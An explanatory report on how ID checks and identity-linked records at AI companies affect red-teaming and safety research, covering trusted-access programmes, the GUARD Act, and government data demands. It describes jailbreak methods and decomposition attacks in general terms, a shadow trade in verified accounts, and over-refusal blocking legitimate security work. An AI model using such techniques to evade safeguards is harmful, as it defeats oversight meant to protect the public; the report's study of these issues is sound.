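# Identity-linked AI use and its effects on red-teaming and safety research

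## What AI safety testing is and what a record of it contains

AI safety testing is the search for ways in which an AI system can fail or do harm. Much of it can be done through an ordinary chatbot account, by typing requests that the system should refuse and recording the responses. The company that runs the chatbot logs those requests, and AI companies have begun asking some users for a passport or driving licence, which links the log to a legal name. An identity-linked record is data that ties an AI account or its activity to a person's legal identity. If a government can read that record or keeps its own copy, people who test AI systems for good reasons may hesitate to do so. How likely that is depends first on who the testers are, what the record contains and who keeps it.

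### Red-teaming and the people who do it

This work is usually called red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, in order to find and fix its weaknesses. The term came to AI from computer security, where a red team is a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation's systems, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red-teaming as a branch of red-teaming in computer security and urges the two communities to pool their methods.

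AI researchers, though, use "red-teaming" more broadly, to cover the search for bad behaviour as well as break-ins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes a system's limitations and its potential for misuse among the things a red team looks for, so a chatbot's abusive reply can be a finding even if nobody has hacked anything. Many testers also work without asking the developer, and Longpre and colleagues use the term for outsiders who test systems already on the market, with or without the company's consent. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) offers a narrower working definition, structured testing that typically takes place in a controlled environment with the developer's collaboration, and notes that the field has no consensus on scope. The difference matters for records because a tester who works with the developer can point to an agreement,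 while an outsider who signs up with a credit card looks to the company like any other customer.

The red-teamer's basic tool against a language model is the jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should block. It may be a role-play, a patient argument, or the same request in another language. Outside researchers have found weak safeguards in languages with little training text, shown that persuasion can get models past their safeguards, and removed safeguards by retraining models through the companies' own interfaces. Longpre and colleagues list these results as having helped the companies' in-house teams. Such work does not necessarily require special access. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, notes that researchers can run adversarial reviews of public systems as they stand, although full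 assurance often requires the developer's cooperation.

The people who test AI systems for safety work in very different settings. AI companies have their own testing staff, and some invite selected outsiders to test a model before release. Others contract the work out. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, includes red-teamers at outsourcing firms who test systems that other companies built, and one participant who worked from a list of assigned keywords with no broader goal to discuss. University researchers and news organisations test the products that the public uses, and news organisations sometimes do so for a lawsuit. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI, OpenAI sought dismissal, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Other testers work independently. Longpre and colleagues report that an artist who found that the image generator Midjourney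 had a "visual plagiarism problem" had his account suspended repeatedly, without warning or justification. The argument for allowing outsiders to test is that companies would otherwise "grade their own homework", as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) puts it.

Software now does much of the attacking in red-teaming. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. The human participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. In their main experiment, Feffer and colleagues launched 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account. An automated run of that size against a company-hosted model would still leave at least 22,500 hostile-looking entries under one customer's name.

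A tester who finds a flaw then has to decide whom to tell. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security or safety flaw to those who can fix it, and sometimes later to the public. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such reports, breaks the process into six steps:

1. A researcher, "not necessarily an academic one", discovers the flaw.
2. The researcher reports it to the vendor, or to a third-party coordinator.
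3. An analyst checks the report and ranks it against others.
4. The vendor develops and tests a remedy.
5. The public learns of the flaw and the remedy.
6. Users and operators install the remedy.

CERT/CC warns that telling the public about a problem before there is a remedy can give attackers the advantage until one arrives. Disclosure practices in AI are not yet settled. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who do not know whether to notify a company before publishing, or whether to release the prompts that worked.

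When a tester reports a flaw under her own name, the company learns little more about her work on that flaw from an identity-linked record. It learns more about the tests that found nothing or that she chose not to report, because the record links those to her too.

### Why a good-faith test can look like misuse

Good-faith research is testing that aims to find and correct flaws and is designed to avoid harm. The US Department of Justice used a similar definition in its 2022 policy, which told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy also requires researchers to use what they learn primarily to make the kind of system they tested, or the people who use it, safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if the person doing it calls it research. Longpre and colleagues apply the definition to AI, where it includes getting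 a model to produce any output that the company's usage policy normally forbids.

Whether a request counts as safety testing depends on its purpose and the care taken, and a log is poor evidence of either. Suppose three people type the same request into a chatbot on the same evening, asking for a text message from a landlord's office that gets a tenant to send her bank details by midnight. A safety researcher wants to know whether the chatbot will refuse to write a scam. A novelist needs the message for a story about a swindler. The third person has a list of tenants' phone numbers and plans to defraud them. For each person, the log records an account, a time, the request and the chatbot's reply. It doesn't record what they do afterwards, when the researcher writes up the result, the novelist pastes the message into a draft and the swindler sends it to tenants.

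Reading further back in the log may not help, because a thorough researcher's record looks the worst of the three. The novelist asks once, while the researcher asks forty times, rewording the request after each refusal until one version works, and then tries that wording on other kinds of fraud.

OpenAI describes the same difficulty in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It says the request "Find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone about to patch a program or someone about to break into one, and that restrictions meant to prevent harm have "historically created friction for good-faith work". OpenAI therefore considers the user as well as the prompt, and lets users it trusts do more. This means a name in the record can clear a tester as well as expose one. Longpre and colleagues, who propose a safe harbor for researchers, also regard telling researchers from attackers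 as the hard part of protecting researchers' accounts, but they think it can be solved, for example by having universities or non-profits vouch for people. HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes, advises researchers to clarify the status of borderline conduct before they engage in it, which is sensible for testers who do not mind the company they ask knowing who they are.

### Three kinds of data

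**Proof of identity** shows that an account holder is a particular person. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added a clause on it to the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. The clause, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas reproduces, covers an image of a government identity document and the details on it, a photo or video of the user's face, "facial geometry templates" and the result of the check. These templates are sets of measurements that software computes from a picture to compare one face with another. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the July changes apply only to consumer accounts, and business and developer accounts come under other terms. However, Anthropic also asks for photo ID from anyone who verifies on an organisation's behalf, according to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*.

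**Account metadata** is data about the account and its use, not what the user typed. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists name, email address, phone number, payment details, device type, IP address with the location it implies, and the dates and times of access. A company can collect all of this without checking identity documents, and it is often enough to identify one person. Companies can also use it to keep suspended users from returning. Longpre and colleagues note that suspended Midjourney users could not simply open new accounts, because of blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses. Timing alone can be revealing, since four hundred requests between two and three in the morning suggest an automated run.

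**Content** is the prompts, the outputs and any files the user uploads. For a red-teamer, this is the sensitive part because it contains the jailbreak.

In their reports on government requests, Anthropic and OpenAI divide user data into only two classes, content and non-content. Anthropic counts prompts and responses as content, and names, email addresses and other basic account information as non-content. OpenAI also counts payment information and transaction history as non-content. Neither company mentions ID scans or face templates in its examples, but these would presumably count as non-content. A government can obtain non-content data from OpenAI with a subpoena, but needs a warrant or its equivalent to obtain content.

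A record of safety testing exposes the tester when it links their prompts to their identity. Without that link, an ID scan shows only that someone has an account, and the prompts show a test but not who ran it. A payment card can supply the link almost as well as a passport.

### Three kinds of custody

In the simplest arrangement, the company or a contractor acting for it holds the record. Anthropic, for example, leaves ID images and selfies with Persona, a verification firm, and accesses them there when needed, such as to review an appeal. The risk to a tester then comes from the company, which could suspend the tester's account or possibly sue.

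However, governments can demand most of the records that companies hold. Anthropic promises not to share identity data beyond itself and its fraud-prevention partners, "except where legally required to respond to valid legal processes". OpenAI's policy on government requests for user data (2026) likewise allows disclosure only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens life or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed non-content data for 307 accounts and content for 84. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, non-content requests rose from 224 in that period to 620 in the first half of 2026, and content requests rose from 75 to 146. The totals do not show whether any of the accounts belonged to a researcher. Gizmodo reported on one early demand that became public, in which US Homeland Security investigators in a child abuse case wanted OpenAI to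 identify the person behind a set of ChatGPT prompts.

A government-retained record is one that a public authority holds. It may be a copy that a company handed over, like the data on those 307 accounts, or a register that the authority compiles, for example under a law that makes companies report who their users are. For a tester, the difference is how many steps an official must take to learn her name. An agency that wants data from OpenAI has to identify the account and specify a period, and OpenAI will tell the user before disclosing anything unless the law forbids that or the case is exceptional. An agency with its own file can search it without going through the company, subject to whatever rules govern the file. The agency also still has its copy if the company later deletes the original.

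### The chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful activity because they fear that someone will watch, punish or misjudge them. An identity check is meant to deter swindlers, so it has a chilling effect only when it deters people with lawful purposes, such as researchers and novelists.

Researchers can also scale back their work without abandoning it. In informal discussions with peers, Longpre and colleagues heard of researchers who waited for someone else to go first, chose milder attacks to study, or shared a finding only with close contacts. They acknowledge that this evidence is skewed because it comes only from people who did the research anyway. The fear they describe is also mainly fear of the company, so we can't assume that fear of a government file would have the same effects.

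For identity-linked records to chill AI safety testing by way of the state, four links have to hold:

1. A record exists that ties the test to a named person.
2. A government holds that record or can get it.
3. Researchers expect harm to come of that.
4. They change what they do as a result.

Each link can fail separately. A researcher who runs an open-weight model on her own machine leaves no log of her prompts with an AI company. Longpre and colleagues give this freedom to test locally, without risk to an account, as a reason Meta's Llama models are popular among red-teamers. A contractor who attacks a system at the client's request may leave a complete record and have little to fear from it. Researchers' expectations may also differ from the law. NTIA noted that a Supreme Court decision which potentially narrowed the main US anti-hacking statute had "not fully dispelled the fears of independent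 researchers". A researcher who moves from ChatGPT to a downloaded model may still do useful work, but she is no longer testing a deployed system with millions of users. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers prefer to test such systems because the risks there are immediate.

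## Identity checks on AI accounts and the case for them

OpenAI and Anthropic ask some users for a passport or driving licence to keep minors off services meant for adults, to resolve doubts about suspicious accounts, and to decide who may use a model's strongest hacking capabilities. Security researchers have the most to gain from the last kind of check, because identifying themselves can give them access to those capabilities.

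### Checks on ordinary accounts

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government ID before using some of its most advanced models through the API, the interface by which other software calls a model. One ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for one person to keep returning under new company names.

For consumer accounts, OpenAI began estimating in January 2026 whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, based on account behaviour, and it gives people it takes for minors a more restricted service. An adult whom the software misjudges can prove her age with a selfie or an ID through Persona, the verification firm that Anthropic also uses. In *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, OpenAI says that it also occasionally asks users for a copy of a government ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services, and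 that it can make no exceptions. The notice does not list what triggers a request or give a storage period.

Reports about Claude's identity checks differ because Anthropic has described the checks in two ways. In June 2026, when its new privacy policy drew attention, a spokesperson said the checks applied to a small subset of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) included that explanation. But that same month, Anthropic wrote on its help page that users might see a verification prompt when they opened certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. The Miami Herald pointed out that this wording was broader than the company's public assurances.

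The help page has proved more accurate, because the checks now extend well beyond appeals. By August Anthropic had added checks on businesses, and by October it required applicants to its cybersecurity programme to verify their identity whether or not their accounts had been flagged. As of late October, the checks still did not apply to every user, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026).

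The ID checks were probably not meant to enforce a June 2026 US order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, although some users guessed they were. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*, Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would flag suspected minors, and named Persona as its partner in April, two months before the order. Gizmodo adds that most US driving licences don't show citizenship anyway.

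It is harder to establish how long Persona keeps the images. Anthropic sets the period, but the privacy policy contains only a general promise to keep personal data no longer than reasonably necessary. CyberInsider found no specific period in it for IDs, selfies or face templates. In June, Anthropic's help page also included a commitment that Persona would delete the data in line with limits set by Anthropic. By August, Anthropic had removed that commitment, and the passage on contractual limits referred to "our fraud prevention partners" instead of Persona. The contracts may still contain the deletion terms, but testers who submit their passports cannot read them.

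### Mandatory age checks

The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill led by the Republican Josh Hawley with Democratic support, would go beyond these occasional checks and require companies to verify the age of anyone who uses an AI chatbot. IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* (2026) says the bill defines "chatbot" broadly enough to cover almost any system that answers open-ended questions, including homework tools and customer support. Companies could not rely on a tick-box, a typed date of birth, or a guess from the user's IP address or device. They would have to use something stronger, such as a government ID, a face scan or financial records.

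The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026. As of early May, the full Senate had not scheduled a vote. The bill would limit how much data companies keep, but it would require them to verify users again from time to time. The industry group NetChoice objects that the collected documents would become "honeypots" for hackers.

A company can check a user's age without learning who they are. Software can estimate age from a face, whereas a passport or bank record also shows the user's name. Whether the GUARD Act produced identity-linked records on a large scale would therefore depend on which method companies chose and whether they kept the document or only the result. States can also regulate chatbots without requiring ID checks. For example, New York's companion-chatbot law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to remind users that they are talking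 to software and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking.

### Trusted access at OpenAI

Under trusted access, unlike an age check, users volunteer for vetting in exchange for stronger capabilities or fewer refusals. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. It had trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to monitor for suspicious activity. The programme was for people whose legitimate work these measures interrupted, with a further invite-only tier for researchers who needed even more permissive models.

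OpenAI's Croatian-language application page, *Zatražite Pouzdani pristup za kibernetičku sigurnost*, gives the terms for business customers in English. The applicant must identify the organisation, name a contact person and explain how the organisation plans to use the access. The person who submits the form must confirm that they have authority to sign for the organisation, then show an official identity document and supply basic business information. OpenAI can ask for more information before or after it grants access. Giving a false answer on the form is a material breach of contract, and so is failing to tell OpenAI in writing when an answer goes out of date.

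Approval covers "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". Participants may analyse malware, research vulnerabilities, plan red-team exercises and carry out responsible disclosure, as long as they do not attack live systems without permission or give practical help to an abuser. Only the organisation's own staff who need the access may use it. Government bodies and their contractors can apply for a separate version, which they may use only for defensive work on an approved government mission or protected infrastructure.

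OpenAI uses classifiers to monitor for misuse, and the customer must report any suspected unauthorised use immediately. OpenAI approves specific organisation IDs, API keys and end-user IDs, so it can trace a request to a particular credential.

OpenAI can suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund, and the terms provide no appeal. The customer must also cover third parties' claims against OpenAI when someone uses the approved credentials in breach of the terms, and the usual caps on a customer's liability do not apply. A large bank can absorb that risk, but it may give a two-person consultancy a stronger reason to stay away than the ID check does.

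### Anthropic's restricted release

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The organisations included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers or the general public had models of similar ability.

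In June Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, which blocked some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools, whereas advantage in cybersecurity used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure.

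Anthropic then widened access to Mythos by limiting what users could do with it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the most dangerous, because a malicious user can steer the model with prompts, while someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has far less opportunity to do harm. From August, Anthropic's business customers could therefore run Mythos 5 over their own code and receive a list of flaws and fixes, but could not prompt the model. This arrangement protects against misuse without much need to know who the user is, but it is of little use to red-teamers, because their work is to choose the prompts.

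People who need to prompt the model directly have to join the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic divided into three tiers in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions as they stood in early December:

| Tier | Work it opens up | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit; an individual's access covers one person | Two days |
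| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

Like OpenAI, Anthropic checks identity and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic gives more detail about the evidence it wants than OpenAI does in its business terms. For example, a testing firm that applies for Red Team Access can cite a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws or a recognised testing accreditation. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and either a recent sample of work or a client's reference.

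Some grounds for refusal have little to do with the applicant's conduct. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists an organisation's legal environment as one such ground, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It reviews every application for the top tier "in collaboration with the US government".

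In exchange for looser safeguards, participants must accept data retention, which Anthropic uses to watch for misuse. By default, they must also allow human review of anything the automated systems flag. Their stored prompts about hacking are therefore linked to a verified name. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Anthropic's strongest models can avoid this storage, but independent researchers on personal plans have no comparable option.

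### The case for knowing who the user is

The argument for verification starts from the fact that a prompt does not show why someone sent it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants to build a virus that escapes the immune system.

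Better detection of harmful prompts does not solve this, because the prompt may contain nothing harmful. An attacker who expects a refusal to "how do I make this virus evade immunity" can split the project into ordinary-looking questions and combine the answers afterwards. Wybitul calls this a decomposition attack. If asked what the information is for, the attacker can invent a laboratory and a research grant in two sentences, but evidence from outside the conversation is harder to fake.

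In Wybitul's proposal, the company and outside experts first sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk, then decide what proof a user needs for each category. In the biology example, basic facts stay open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an ID check, and detailed questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier assigns each answer the model produces to a category, and the system checks whether the user has the matching credential. If not, the system refuses and shows what proof is needed. In borderline cases, it can review the output before answering and log more.

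The proposal is most persuasive for requests that models refuse today. If a company offers verification only for those requests, nobody is worse off, because a legitimate user can still accept the refusal or prove who she is and get her answer. Wybitul estimates that an ordinary ID check has a one-time cost of under $2 per user.

To stop decomposition attacks, the system must also refuse questions that models now answer. Wybitul accepts that this would burden honest users but estimates that the burden would be small. Even a crude system that required verification for every question related to pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. For comparison, an existing set of safety classifiers wrongly refused about 0.5%.

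That average doesn't show how unevenly the friction would be spread. Most people never ask about pathogens, so nearly all of it would fall on biologists, students of biology and people who test how models handle biology. A red-teamer who works on the subject might meet the barrier on most of her prompts. The estimate also covers only how often the system would interrupt people, not how many would give up when it did. Wybitul acknowledges that nobody has yet built and tested the full system.

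A biosafety certificate is evidence of a user's purpose, since it shows that they have been trained to handle dangerous material and have a professional reason to ask. A passport shows only who they are. Wybitul therefore expects ID checks to work mainly by leaving an audit trail for investigators and by deterring misuse by people who know they could be traced. Deterrence improves security, but it depends on the same fear of being identified that might put off legitimate researchers.

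Identity checks also make bans harder to escape. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. If a banned user needs only a new email address to return, he can be back within minutes. A company that has seen his passport and face can recognise him when he tries again, and a live selfie makes it harder for him to use someone else's document that he has found or copied.

Identity checks make abuse harder but not impossible. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (November 2026) described a shadow trade in Russia that gets Claude accounts through verification with the documents of citizens of other former Soviet states. The evidence is thin because Life.ru, a state-funded outlet, relied on a Telegram channel, but one would expect such a trade once verified accounts have value. The buyer gets a working account whose activity is recorded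 under the name of the person whose passport he used. Checks can still do some good, because each new account costs money and requires somebody's cooperation. They are more likely to stop a casual abuser than a well-funded group, which can buy documents in bulk.

The most direct benefit for security researchers is that less of their legitimate work gets blocked. The Cyber Verification Program is for people whose legitimate work Claude blocks, although Anthropic warns that its safeguards will still stop some permitted work while it refines them.

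The benefit is limited to some kinds of red-teaming. Anthropic's programme loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so it does not help researchers who study dangerous biology or abusive chat. And someone testing whether the public version of Claude will help a criminal needs an account with the same safeguards the criminal would face, not one on which Anthropic has relaxed them.

### Who gets left out

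Unaffiliated researchers can take part in Anthropic's programme, but only at the lowest tier. An independent bug hunter can analyse malware and confirm that a flaw is real. However good her record, she cannot get the access meant for developing exploits unless she applies through an organisation. Universities count as organisations, but Anthropic's list of evidence for Red Team Access is written for companies' in-house teams, testing firms and government teams. A university laboratory that studies attack methods would have to fit one of those descriptions. The cap exists because an organisation can enforce security controls and answer for its staff in a way that one person can't, but it restricts a group that does much of the uninvited testing.

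Others have no document that Anthropic accepts. It takes original, physical photo IDs from "most countries", but rejects digital driving licences, temporary paper IDs, student cards and anything expired. Someone waiting for a replacement passport may have no other accepted ID.

Users can also lose their accounts after submitting a valid document. In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) collected complaints from people who had lost their accounts immediately after uploading Russian passports. One was a paying subscriber living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic officially offers Claude. Others wrote from Georgia and Armenia. A user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic cited "a large number of signals" that he had broken its usage policy but did not name a violation.

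These complaints don't establish that nationality was the cause. Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published, its list of supported countries contains no rule about citizenship, and some holders of Chinese passports passed the check although China is not on the list either. In June, Anthropic's help page listed "account creation from an unsupported location" as one reason for a ban after verification, which could explain some cases. A further report in November, that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies even if they worked abroad, concerned an existing rule, which Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) traced to the previous year. The episode does show that a user who submits a passport to prove her identity also discloses her nationality, and may have no way to learn whether it counted against her.

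People who lose an account can appeal. Between January and June 2026 Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans of all kinds and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every nine or ten appeals. The totals don't separate out bans that followed an ID check, and they leave out people who had a good case but never appealed. Still, mistaken bans are common enough to matter to a researcher who depends on one account, especially if the company can now recognise her when she opens another.

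Some testers need to stay fully anonymous. An employee who suspects that her company's chatbot is unsafe may want to check before she tells anyone. A researcher abroad may fear her government more than she fears Anthropic. Persona's reputation will not reassure either of them. According to Gizmodo, researchers found earlier in 2026 that the firm had been checking users' biometric data against government watchlists, and Discord then dropped plans to use it for age checks. Anonymity can also improve the test, because a company that knows which accounts belong to auditors could treat them better than other accounts.

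Wybitul concedes that linking identities to requests creates a risk of surveillance, and recommends clear privacy policies and logging tools that protect privacy. These measures can limit who reads the record, but the company must still know which credentials belong to which account. Credentials that prove a qualification without revealing a name might avoid the problem. Until companies accept them, anonymous testers depend on ordinary accounts, which most people can still open without an ID. Trusted access leaves those accounts in place, but the GUARD Act would require an age check to use them. If a company chose to check passports, anonymous testers in the United States would have no lawful way to use its accounts.

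## How identity records can reach a government

An identity-linked record normally stays with the AI company or its contractor until an official demands it or the company decides to report the user. Courts can extend how long a record is kept. Governments can decide who may use a model, or require companies to identify their customers. In most of these cases, an official still has to ask for a particular user's data. The exceptions are referrals to police and reports required by law, in which the company gives a government the user's details without being asked.

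### Demands for a user's data

In US criminal investigations, the main law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which sets stricter requirements for more revealing data. Investigators can get basic subscriber information, such as a name, an address, a means of payment, and the times and network addresses of the user's sessions, with a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval. To get other account records, they need a court order, which requires specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation. To get content, they need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The Act itself does not require a warrant for some older content, but a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires one for email, and technology companies have generally insisted on a warrant since.

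An identity check makes the subpoena more useful to investigators because OpenAI can then confirm who the user is. Otherwise, it can give them only the name she typed and whatever her card or network address suggests. The passport image is not on the Act's list of subscriber information, so investigators would probably need a court order to get it from OpenAI. The protection for a copy held by Persona is less clear, because the Act covers only certain communications, storage and processing services, and a verification firm may not provide any of these.

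Congress wrote the Act decades before chatbots existed. According to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production*, no reported decision squarely settles whether a one-to-one conversation with a chatbot is a protected communication. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn argues that it is in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026). For over twenty years, courts have treated the data that passes between a browser and a website as electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end, and they have counted search queries as content. On her reading, prompts and responses both qualify, so investigators need a warrant to obtain them.

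Federal practice so far fits that view. When Homeland Security investigators sought the ChatGPT user in the child abuse case, their application cited the Act, although Pfefferkorn warns that the agent may have reused a template for email warrants. The FBI also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to xAI's chatbot, Grok. But xAI's policy mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants, so its users are less certain than OpenAI's users about what investigators must show.

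If a court held that the Act did not cover chatbots, users would depend on the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in 1970s cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers, people generally lose that protection for information they give a business. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to apply the doctrine to a week of phone location records, partly because such records reveal so much about a person's life. The digital-rights group EFF argues that the government also needs a warrant for chat logs, since a single thread can expose what people once kept in a diary. That argument is strong for prompts but weaker for a tester's name and passport, which she knowingly gave to the company, much as she would to a bank.

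In a reverse-prompt warrant, investigators describe a prompt and ask who typed it, rather than naming an account and asking for its contents as they usually do. Homeland Security's warrant sought only one user, but Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find one account from its prompts could presumably list every account that had entered the same words. For now, OpenAI's rule that a demand must identify the account is an obstacle to such warrants. Google's experience suggests that they could spread quickly. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, which seek data on every phone near a place at a certain time, they grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

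Red-teamers would be unusually exposed to a reverse-prompt search. Jailbreaks circulate in papers and public collections, and testers copy them word for word to see whether they still work. A warrant for the identity of everyone who had entered a particular jailbreak would cover those testers as well as anyone who had used it to commit a crime.

The Supreme Court has made such searches somewhat easier to challenge. In June 2026 it ruled 6 to 3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had carried out a search when they made Google supply location data for phones near a bank robbery (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the search was reasonable. Because the case concerned location data, prosecutors can still argue that prompts are different. Before the ruling, Pfefferkorn predicted that the losing side would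 "split hairs" in this way.

If a tester asks a chatbot whether her work is legal, that conversation could also become evidence. In a criminal case in New York, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that about 31 documents recording a defendant's exchanges with an AI tool were not privileged. The defendant had asked the tool for reports on his defence strategy and the charges he expected, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Think Before You Chat* (2026).

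The companies report how often governments request data. The numbers in brackets count the requests after which the company disclosed data. OpenAI's summary for 2026 does not include this count.

| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 (10) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
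| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for both content and non-content data grew about elevenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. They are still very rare for a service that more than a billion people use each week, and Pfefferkorn called the earlier numbers "shockingly minuscule". A typical user has almost no chance of being the subject of a request. A red-teamer's chance is probably higher, since her account holds the kind of prompts that attract investigators, but the size of the difference can't be calculated from these figures.

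Companies do not always hand over data. OpenAI disclosed nothing in response to about a third of the non-content requests it received in late 2025, and Anthropic disclosed nothing in 13 of 20 cases. Anthropic also encourages agencies to approach its customers directly where possible. If someone tests through a university's or employer's account, an administrator might therefore be the first to hear of a demand.

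National security demands follow separate rules. The FBI can use a national security letter, which needs no judge, to request limited information about a user's identity, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows the government to seek content as well. Anthropic reports these demands only as a combined range, after a one-year delay. For 2024 it reported 0–99, which could mean none. Researchers outside the United States have less protection, because Section 702 of FISA allowed agencies to collect foreigners' communications from US companies without an individual warrant. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026, but Lau and colleagues report that agencies were expected to continue this collection under existing certifications until March 2027.

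### Orders to keep what users delete

An official can obtain only records that still exist, so deletion protects a tester if it happens before the official asks for the records. OpenAI normally schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days. In 2025, *The New York Times* and other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement persuaded a court to make the company keep deleted chats as possible evidence that people used ChatGPT to get the publishers' articles.

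In January, the court refused a request to preserve all the logs, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked to delete. By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a privacy law required deletion.

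It covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most API use. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or API customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing their prompts, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). A researcher at a university with an Edu licence could therefore still delete her tests, while an independent researcher on a personal plan could not.

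OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to reconsider the order, and he refused on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some people would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright. Red-teamers have good reasons to delete chats, such as keeping a working jailbreak out of other people's hands, but a court following that reasoning might take their caution as a sign of guilt.

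OpenAI's general duty to keep deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the chats it had already stored, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of web domains the publishers had listed. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was still storing data from April to September under a legal hold and was not handing any of it over at that time.

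The publishers did receive other chats. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes them as a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. The sample excluded deleted and temporary chats. OpenAI also removed personal details, though it was unclear how thoroughly, according to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025).

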